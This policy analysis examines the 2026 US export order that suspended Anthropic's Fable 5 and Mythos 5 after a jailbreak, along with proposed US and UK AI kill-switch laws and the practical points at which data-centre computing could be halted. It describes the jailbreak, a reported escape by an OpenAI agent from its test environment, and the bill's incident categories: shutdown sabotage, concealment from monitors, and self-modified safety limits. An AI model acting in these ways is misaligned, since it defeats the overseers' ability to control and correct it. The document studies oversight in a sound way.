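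The status page also announced the suspension more than an hour before Willison lost access. A government relying on the company's notice would have concluded too early that the halt was complete. An outsider could check the suspension with a simple script because Fable 5 was publicly available.

Only Anthropic received the order, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also had to act because they offered Fable 5 through their own cloud services. Anthropic could pass the order on to them because it controlled who was allowed to sell the model, so the government needed only Anthropic to comply. The government would have found it much harder to withdraw a model whose weights anyone could download.

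### Why a selective order cut off everyone

The order's terms left Americans free to use both models. A "foreign person" is an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organization not incorporated in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell in real time which of its users were foreign persons.

Anthropic could not have determined users' citizenship from their location alone. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but an American may be working in Paris and a French citizen in Boston. Many people also use Anthropic's models through another company's product, so Anthropic may never deal with them directly. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

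The penalties also made a total cutoff the safer choice for Anthropic. Serving one foreign user without a licence could have been a violation, but nothing in the order penalised the company for cutting off an American by mistake. Uganda's election shutdown order had explicitly set a similar all-or-nothing rule for network operators, and Lutnick's letter had much the same effect without stating such a rule.

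Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees. This exception was simpler to apply because Anthropic knew which organisations were its customers and no longer had to check anyone's nationality. If the first letter had included such a list, some hospitals, utilities or security teams might have kept their access throughout.

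Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. Such checks would allow a narrower halt, but would also make it easier for a government to exclude people by nationality.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, mostly through published rules. It can also privately send a company an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

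The government did not publish the letter to Anthropic, but Bloomberg did on June 16. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. One is a section of the 2018 act that covers interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

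Lawyers called the order unprecedented mainly because of its breadth. The regulation on military intelligence concerns certain countries, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown concedes that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but it still considers a worldwide rule on these grounds unprecedented.

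A more basic doubt is whether using a model counts as an export at all. The law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets only an answer, while the model weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release is a considerable stretch. The Commerce Department issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department clearly had that power already.

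The government could argue that access to a model may give away some of the underlying technology, because someone could ask the model huge numbers of questions and train a rival on its answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review answers that the rules on deemed exports exclude finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code.

The other reply is that the answers themselves are controlled technology when they contain information needed for a cyberattack. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) takes this theory seriously but points out that it covers only dangerous answers. To justify blocking all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

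Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view seems more accurate for ordinary users, given the department's earlier opinions. The government's case is stronger for employees who could handle the weights directly.

The order also needed very few people to approve it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The department could therefore impose the restriction alone, but an ordinary licence to get around it would also have involved the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review licence applications. Unlike an Indian shutdown order, which has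 an expiry date, Lutnick's letter was to last "until further notice".

### What worried the government

David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, gave the fullest account of the government's case. He said a trusted partner of both sides had shown officials the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable 5. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

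The concern was reasonable because Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and even a harmless bypass could have been a sign that someone would find a worse one. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached the level of Mythos.

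Officials had also begun to distrust how Anthropic chose its partners. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have been more the trigger than the cause.

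### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow. In the statement that Willison reproduced, the company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It said the flaws found were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that several weaker ones could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

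Katie Moussouris, an outside expert and the chief executive of Luta Security, broadly agreed. After reading Amazon's findings, she told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Anthropic had given her the findings, but her opinion is still useful because few people outside the dispute had seen them.

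The company also objected to the procedure, saying the government had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that if officials withdrew every company's models over jailbreaks like this one, nearly all new releases would stop. Many security experts think every current model is vulnerable to some form of jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

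Anthropic has the better evidence about what the jailbreak revealed. It had a stake in the results of its tests, but it named the models it used, and other people can repeat the work. Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings. The more important question was how likely a more serious jailbreak was, and the tests can't show that. Anthropic could say only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by June 30.

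Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own risk evaluation, and said that such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified a worldwide withdrawal.

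Some observers suspected a political motive, which the public record neither confirms nor rules out. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February, after a dispute over military contracts. Dean Ball, who had worked briefly in the administration, wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, as Kahn reported.

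### What kept running

Anthropic's other models stayed online. The error message that ended Willison's test included an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Notion, which makes note-taking and office software, switched its customers' automated agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). Anthropic could presumably use the freed servers for this extra demand or for other work, and nothing published shows that any of its hardware stood idle.

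No one has published evidence that Anthropic deleted the model weights. The company probably kept running at least Fable 5 internally, because it spent the period comparing the model with others and developing a better filter for it. The order restricted foreigners' access, so American employees could continue this work.

Some early users kept access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos that Anthropic had offered to about 200 organisations. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos both confirmed they could still use it. Because this version was not Mythos 5, their access is not evidence that the cutoff of the two named models failed.

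Anthropic had some discretion over who could keep the preview, but it was unclear how it decided. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Project Glasswing, but learned after the order that it would not get access. The letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but its licensing clause referred more loosely to "the Mythos or Fable models", so Anthropic may have thought it risky to give a foreign agency access to any version.

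How well the halt worked depends on what the government was trying to stop. It seems to have kept foreigners almost completely away from the abilities of Mythos 5, but it did very little to stop people from doing what the Amazon researchers had done, because they could do the same with models that remained on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

### Effects on customers and foreign governments

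Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians working from Canada. Its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (quoted in Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion also said Fable 5 was integral to building and running its platform (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). That is a strong claim about a model that had been available for only three days, and a company seeking an injunction has an incentive to describe its losses as severe.

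The harm to most customers was probably modest. Few could have come to depend on Fable 5 so quickly, and they had an older model to fall back on. Notion's incident lasted almost 19 days, but the company rated it minor on its status page. The harm would have been much greater if the government had withdrawn a model that businesses had used for a year, or every model from one company at once.

Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of $965 billion, and the order gave investors reason to doubt that the company could keep selling its best models. It still complied the same night, while objecting in public. Telecoms operators have often obeyed shutdown orders under similar threats, though Anthropic could criticise the government without much fear for its employees' safety.

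Foreign governments mainly learned that Washington could take away a tool they had come to want for their own defence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities. It doesn't measure the damage, and some of those allies had only just gained access. At a summit of the G7 group of rich democracies in France on June 17, with President Trump in the room, Amodei urged leaders not to "splinter" in how they regulated AI.

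### How access came back

At first, nobody outside the government knew what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. Its technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend, but the first talks ended on June 16 without a deal. Two days later, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for new controls on emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

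Anthropic and the government negotiated the answers privately. According to Fortune (2026), officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use Mythos 5, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. The model with fewer safeguards came back first because the government knew who would be using it.

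Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own services, and the cloud companies followed. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of American organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access.

Anthropic's new filter blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming, so customers got back a slightly less useful product. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing and research. These commitments went well beyond fixing the original flaw and may improve safety, but the government obtained them while it was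 keeping two of the company's main products off the market and had published no conditions for their return.

The controls ended a week after Legion filed its lawsuit, so the suit had little time to affect the outcome. The Delhi High Court faced the same timing problem with an internet shutdown the following month.

The order also influenced other AI companies. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. In July, Kessler told Congress that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's process for new models. That process was voluntary under the president's executive order of June 2.

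## Which laws would let a government halt AI systems?

The United States and the United Kingdom have no law written for shutting down a dangerous AI system, though legislators in each country proposed one in 2026. The American bill would let a cabinet member order a shutdown after an incident, while the British proposal would let a minister close an entire data centre. Neither clearly covers a dangerous model that its developer is still training.

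### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on July 23, 2026. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive had admitted the day before that one of the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), also mentions the June order against Anthropic, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, so the version introduced ten days later may differ.

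The bill gives the main role to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at cloud prices. A company must comply if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

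The revenue test leaves a gap because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A new company could release a very capable model in February and stay outside the law until the following January, however fast its sales grew. The wording is also ambiguous for established companies, because it could mean that the $500 million has to come from one particular model. In that case, a model would never be covered in the year of its release. The drafters probably meant the combined revenue from all of a company's large models, but they should make that explicit.

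A developer that only publishes its model weights for download probably falls outside the bill too, since it runs no service for customers. But the Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after, taking into account how companies release their weights, so a future Secretary could widen the law considerably without going back to Congress.

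### What companies would have to be able to do

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to write rules requiring each company to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill would also require the Secretary to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. That last option could prevent a lot of harm, just as an older model made the loss of Fable 5 in June less disruptive.

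The bill would not require companies to practise a shutdown. The agency would publish voluntary standards for shutting down an AI system, but these are due after 180 days, so companies might have to build a shutdown switch three months before the standards are published.

### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

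- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

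Only the second kind requires harm, so a coding agent that hid a failed test from a monitor might technically qualify, even though the press release describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The main limit is that the Secretary's response must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

The definition may also be too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws) or other structured testing. Oddly, this leaves it unclear whether the definition covers the incident that prompted the bill, because OpenAI's agent was being tested when it escaped. The government could argue that the test ended once the agent broke into a real company, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that it didn't.

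The bill probably wouldn't have authorised the June order either. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which is a case of a person misusing a model rather than a model pursuing its own goal. Nobody had reported deaths or large losses. The press release says the bill addresses models with insufficient guardrails, but the list of incidents gives the government little basis to act on weak guardrails alone. Officials would probably use export law again, because the bill leaves that power in place.

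### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model weights and operating records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then have to verify this through an audit, an inspection or similar means. These checks would be an improvement on the June suspension, which Anthropic announced before it was complete.

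The government might hear about an incident far too late, though. A company would have 15 days to report one after learning of it, which is a long time if a model is copying itself or attacking other systems.

Under the bill, a company whose product the Secretary had shut down would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, if it filed within 60 days. Neither step would automatically pause the order, although the court could probably suspend it under its general powers.

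Disobeying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $20 million is about 15 times its average daily revenue from the technology. For one earning $50 billion a year from it, the fine is about 15 percent of a day's revenue, so such a company might find it cheaper to pay for a while than to lose its main product. A court order compelling compliance, which the government could also seek, would probably worry that company more.

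The bill also makes an exception for "technical defects". If a defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill does not treat it as a violation. Read literally, this exception could excuse a company whose off switch failed in an emergency.

### Training runs, unreleased models and early warnings

The bill does not mention training. It says an emergency order "may include" the four listed actions, so the Secretary could argue that a proportionate response to an incident also includes ending a training run. But companies would not have to prepare for such an order, and they would have good grounds to challenge it.

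It is less clear whether the law covers unreleased models. It would cover a company that already sells AI on a large scale, and a model the company used only internally could count as covered technology if it cost enough to develop. The Secretary could then probably order the company to stop running that model. The law would not cover a company that had never released anything, however capable its internal models were.

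The bill gives the government no clear power to order a halt before an incident. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in the press release that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions a credible risk only where it describes the abilities that the Secretary should consider requiring companies to have. A company could therefore be required to have the ability to halt a system that poses such a risk, but the government could not make the company use it.

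This gap matters less where the listed incidents could serve as early warnings, as several could. A model that sabotaged a shutdown instruction, for example, would trigger the power before anyone was hurt. The gap is larger for dangers that come from people. If terrorists used a model to design a weapon, the first covered incident might be the attack itself.

### Britain's last-resort power

The British proposal would cover data centres as well as AI models. It began as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that brings data centres and other important services under stricter security rules. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled the amendment as new clause 12 (NC12), titled *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). Computer Weekly reported that eleven other MPs from several parties supported it, as did ControlAI, a campaign group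 that also backs the American bill. Sobel told MPs in a debate on June 2 that there was "no big red button" for shutting down a dangerous data centre (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies*, 2026).

NC12 would allow the government to make regulations giving a Secretary of State the power to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer networks, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks include large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

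The bill defines a data centre to include its electricity supply and cooling as well as the space for computers, according to *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith. A direction to shut one down could therefore stop the hardware, which the American bill's four listed actions do not clearly do. It would also stop every other customer's work in the building.

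NC12 takes preparation much more seriously than the American bill. Regulations would have to set requirements for:

- equipment that lets a data centre comply with a shutdown direction
- secure channels through which the minister can reach the operator
- regular exercises in receiving a direction and carrying it out
- an incident report, and measures to prevent a repeat, before the data centre may reopen

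India's shutdown rules work quickly partly because each operator has appointed someone to receive orders. NC12 would add practice, which is probably just as important, since an untested off switch may fail when used. The reopening requirement fills the gap that Perez found in existing AI rules.

Failing to meet these requirements would be a criminal offence. If officials reasonably believed that someone had committed this offence or was about to, the regulations could let them close the premises or turn off systems themselves. DW points out that even if the American bill passed, the government would still rely on private companies to cooperate. NC12 could let officials act without that cooperation, but they would still need to know which machines to switch off and how to do it safely.

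### NC12's limits

The minister would have to report each direction and its reasons to Parliament within seven days, and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in both houses. Under NC12, an operator could ask the High Court to cancel or change officials' enforcement action, such as closing a building, or to award compensation. That right does not cover the original direction, so an operator that obeyed immediately would presumably have to use ordinary judicial review, which is a less clear remedy.

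The clause covers training runs only indirectly. Under the clause, an AI system is "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in the UK, or providers of essential services, have access to it. A model still in training would not normally qualify, so it could not trigger the power. If a deployed system caused an emergency, the minister could close the whole data centre, including any training run inside it. An unreleased model that escaped and attacked the electricity grid might not trigger the power.

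Sobel described a broader power, which would apply where there was sufficient evidence that things would go wrong and would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. The text lets a minister act before a catastrophe, because it requires only a reasonable likelihood of one. But some network must already have been compromised, and a developer could train a superintelligent model without compromising any network. NC12 mentions superintelligent AI only in a duty to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of emergencies.

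### The Lords version and the government's answer

The House of Commons passed the bill on June 16, 2026 without NC12. In August, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a revised version of the clause in the House of Lords, Parliament's second chamber. His version would extend the power and the preparation duties to companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale, even if they don't own a data centre (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). Anyone who failed to comply could face up to two years in prison.

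The revision also introduced a drafting mistake. The added provision on penalties changed the numbering, but the cross-references were not updated, so the right to go to the High Court referred to the list of penalties instead of the powers to close premises. This would be easy to fix, but if it were left, a court might have to work out during an emergency what Parliament had meant.

On September 11 the Cabinet Office rejected the call for a kill switch, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). That week the government had also declined to support Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, though it was "exploring" narrower action (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

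The Cabinet Office's objection holds for models that run abroad. Britain has no developer of general-purpose models of its own (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*), and closing a data centre near London would not stop an American company from serving British customers from Virginia. But NC12 did not depend on turning off all AI. A dangerous system might run on machines in Britain, and the objection is not a good reason for the government to have no power over those machines.

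Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, supported the Lords proposal but argued in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that Britain's reliance on foreign technology already gives other countries a kill switch over its infrastructure. Boost would gain if British customers moved to British providers, but the June order had just shown that Washington could cut off foreign users of an American model within hours.

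### What the government proposed instead

The government's alternative focuses on preparation and investigation. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on October 12, the AI minister promised plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and said ministers were considering how to get near misses identified and reported (Narayan, 2026). The accompanying press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), warned that a major incident with AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. That is also an argument for having a shutdown power ready, but neither document proposed one.

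On October 19 the government tabled its own AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith, who opposes the clause, says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and punish those that refuse. The law could cover a foreign developer as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre used the developer's model.

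Neither account mentions a power to shut anything down, so the clause is probably no substitute for NC12. It could still help in an emergency, because a minister who had never seen test results would find it hard to judge whether a shutdown was justified. Smith complained on October 24 that the clause was introduced at the last substantive stage for amendments, and that Parliament's only real chance to examine it would likely be the following Monday.

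The government had meanwhile proposed another power that could halt some uses of AI. The cyber minister's amendments, published in early September in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), would let a minister direct important organisations to stop using a supplier's product if it posed a risk to national security. A direction could require them to remove or disable goods and facilities. Nothing in the wording excludes AI, so a minister could presumably tell an electricity company to disconnect a particular model, although the developer could keep running it for everyone else.

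This power has much weaker public safeguards than the kill switch the government rejected. A direction would have to be necessary and proportionate, but a minister could withhold the reasons and forbid the recipient from revealing that the direction existed. MPs had already argued about secrecy over the bill's original national security powers. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting)* (2026), Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, complained that the minister had told him some part of Parliament would be able to scrutinise even redacted directions, but a later letter described only the government's "default position".

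### Other American bills and the EU

Several other American proposals would let the government block a dangerous model before anything goes wrong. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. On-site evaluators could learn of a problem long before a company had to report it under Lieu's bill, but most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

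Under Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, the government could block a model only after showing a judge that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported. This requirement would offer the strongest protection against a repeat of the June order, since the letter Anthropic received contained no technical findings. It might also make the power to block models useless when officials have worrying but incomplete evidence, or when the danger is serious but not imminent.

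Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to wait for deaths or for a model to escape. But the power mainly regulates the EU market, so the company could keep training the model or sell it elsewhere.

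### How the safeguards compare

India's rules are a useful benchmark because officials have used them hundreds of times, and their weaknesses are well known.

| Safeguard | India's 2024 shutdown rules | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Order and reasons, with no deadline | Report to Congress, with no deadline; notice to users | Report to Parliament within seven days, then a debate |
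| Time limit | 15 days per order, renewable | None | None |
| Review | Senior civil servants, who may set the order aside | The same Secretary, then a federal appeals court | High Court, but only for enforcement action |
| Trigger | Public emergency or public safety | A listed incident that has already occurred | A network compromise involving AI that poses a catastrophic risk |
| Restart | When the order expires | Not specified | After an incident report and preventive measures |

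NC12 has the best publication rule because its seven-day deadline makes it hard to hide an order until people lose interest. Lieu's bill would probably make most shutdowns public anyway, since companies would have to notify their users. But the government's reasons might stay private, because the report goes to Congress and the bill exempts from freedom of information laws any nonpublic information that companies submit.

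The most important advantage of both AI proposals is probably that their triggers are narrower than the one in India's shutdown law. Indian officials have used "public safety" to justify shutdowns for protests and exams, but an exam would be much harder to describe as a loss-of-control incident. The American trigger still needs a minimum level of seriousness, because a Secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find some minor concealment by one of its models.

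The lack of a time limit is the biggest weakness these laws share. An order with no end date gives the government enormous bargaining power, as Anthropic found in June. There is still a reasonable argument for leaving a limit out, since a dangerous model does not become safe after 15 days, and an order that expired automatically could allow it back online.

An expiry date alone would not be enough, because officials could keep renewing the order, as they have in India. A better rule would let a minister order a halt immediately but require a court to approve any extension beyond a few days. The government could then act on incomplete evidence in an emergency, which Anthropic's draft would make difficult, but it would soon have to show that evidence to an independent judge. The judge would need access to classified material and technical advice. The judge should also be able to keep a model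 offline while ordering the government to explain what would make it safe to restart.

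## What would have to be switched off, how fast, and would the halt hold?

A government could probably stop a large AI data centre within about an hour if its operators cooperated. Making a halt last would be much harder. One country acting alone could stop only part of the world's AI computing, and the rest would be more than enough to train and run powerful models.

### Five places to act

A halt could act at five control points. The times below are rough estimates for an operator that has prepared, except for the serving system, where the June 2026 order provides a real case.

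| Control point | Who holds it | What it stops | Speed | Main damage | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving system | AI developer, and cloud companies that resell its models | Customers' access | Minutes once someone acts; under five hours from the June order | Lost service | Send the model a request |
| Job scheduler | Developer or cloud company | A chosen computation | Seconds to minutes | Work done since the last save | Records, or inspectors with access to the machines |
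| Chips | Chip owner | Everything on those chips | Minutes | Other jobs on the same chips | Power readings inside the building |
| Building | Owner or site operator | Every tenant's work | About 30 minutes for an orderly stop | Unrelated customers, possibly hardware | Inspectors on site |
| Power feed | Utility or grid operator | Grid supply, but not backup power | Under a second | The stability of the grid | Electricity meter, if the site has no generators |

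An engineer can use the job scheduler, the software that assigns computations to chips, to cancel one training run and leave everything else running. This is the least disruptive way to stop a particular project, but also the easiest to fake. A company could restart the run under another name, and the building would use about as much electricity as before. Anthropic halted its own cybersecurity evaluations within a day in July 2026, but officials dealing with an unwilling company would be relying on the company's own records.

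Operators can turn off the chips remotely. They can also cut the fast links between servers, which would end a large training run but let each server keep running any model small enough to fit on it. This might be useful if the government is worried about a new model but wants existing services to continue.

Closing a building may involve several companies. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, so a government can send the order to the owner if the company renting it refuses. But SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so closing one of its sites could stop several companies' work at once.

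### Which measures are ready

Barnett and colleagues graded possible halt measures by how ready the technology was in 2025. "High" means there are no technological hurdles, and "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort. "Low" means a measure has no working prototypes, or nobody has settled important parts of its design.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| High | Tracking chip shipments; inspecting data centres; controls installed at the data centre, such as switches that turn off its chips |
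| Medium | Gathering AI chips into a few declared data centres; keeping model weights secure; chips that can only do inference |
| Low | Chips that report their own location or enforce limits themselves; monitoring through software; control of consumer hardware; models that run only on particular chips |

The measures that are ready mostly need people, legal authority and access to the site. Those that would matter most against an uncooperative owner, or for hardware that nobody has located, are not ready. A high grade also doesn't mean that anyone has installed the equipment. A switch that turns off a building's chips may be simple to build, but a government can't use it in an emergency if it is still only a proposal.

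Barnett and colleagues claim that stopping an AI confined to data centres is fairly straightforward. That seems right, provided that officials know which data centres it is using. To find out, they suggest tracing the AI's internet address. They also suggest requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities, so that an AI would find it harder to rent more machines. If the AI had already spread to personal computers, they think that tracking it down could be effectively impossible. Few good options would then be left, and the last resorts they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using cyber weapons.

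### Texas's power to disconnect data centres

Some American data centres already have to prepare for a forced loss of grid power. Texas's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, sets rules for new sites that draw at least 75 megawatts (MW). When the grid is close to running short, the grid operator, ERCOT, can have utilities tell sites with large backup generators to run them or use less power. For most large customers connected after 2025, the utility must also have the equipment to cut their supply during rolling blackouts.

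In July 2026 the state's utility commission applied the law to a 260 MW AI data centre planned beside a wind farm. The site must be able to disconnect fully from the grid within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, according to the law firm White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers in first net metering*. The developer, Crusoe, objected that shutting down that fast could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated these as commercial risks the company had accepted in exchange for a faster grid connection. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT should give 60 minutes' warning when possible, and that the operator may volunteer to respond within 10 minutes.

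This is the best available benchmark for how fast a regulator thinks a large AI site can go offline, but it has not yet been tested. In September 2026, more than a year after the law took effect, ERCOT was still asking companies to comment on how it would carry out these instructions (*Workshop to share proposed operational framework for implementing SB6-related Large Load curtailments*, 2026).

The law is also meant to protect the grid, not to stop computers. A site that switches to its own generators does what ERCOT needs and can keep its chips running. At the wind farm site, Crusoe is also building 933 MW of gas turbines that will not connect to the grid, so ERCOT could not stop the computers they supply by cutting the grid connection. An order to halt AI would have to cover batteries and generators as well as grid power.

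Curtailment rules may, over time, make cutting grid power a less effective way to halt computing. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, told Utility Dive that the ruling essentially requires such sites to have full backup capacity, though he called this an untested assumption. When owners buy more generators to cope with grid emergencies, their sites also become harder to shut down by cutting grid power.

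The 75 MW threshold is too high for an AI halt. Epoch AI estimates that the computing hardware at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, draws 1,246 MW and has the computing power of 1,475,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. At the same efficiency, and allowing for cooling, a site just under 75 MW could hold the equivalent of roughly 60,000 to 75,000 H100s, which is within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips that Barnett estimated for training a frontier model.

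### When Virginia's data centres left the grid

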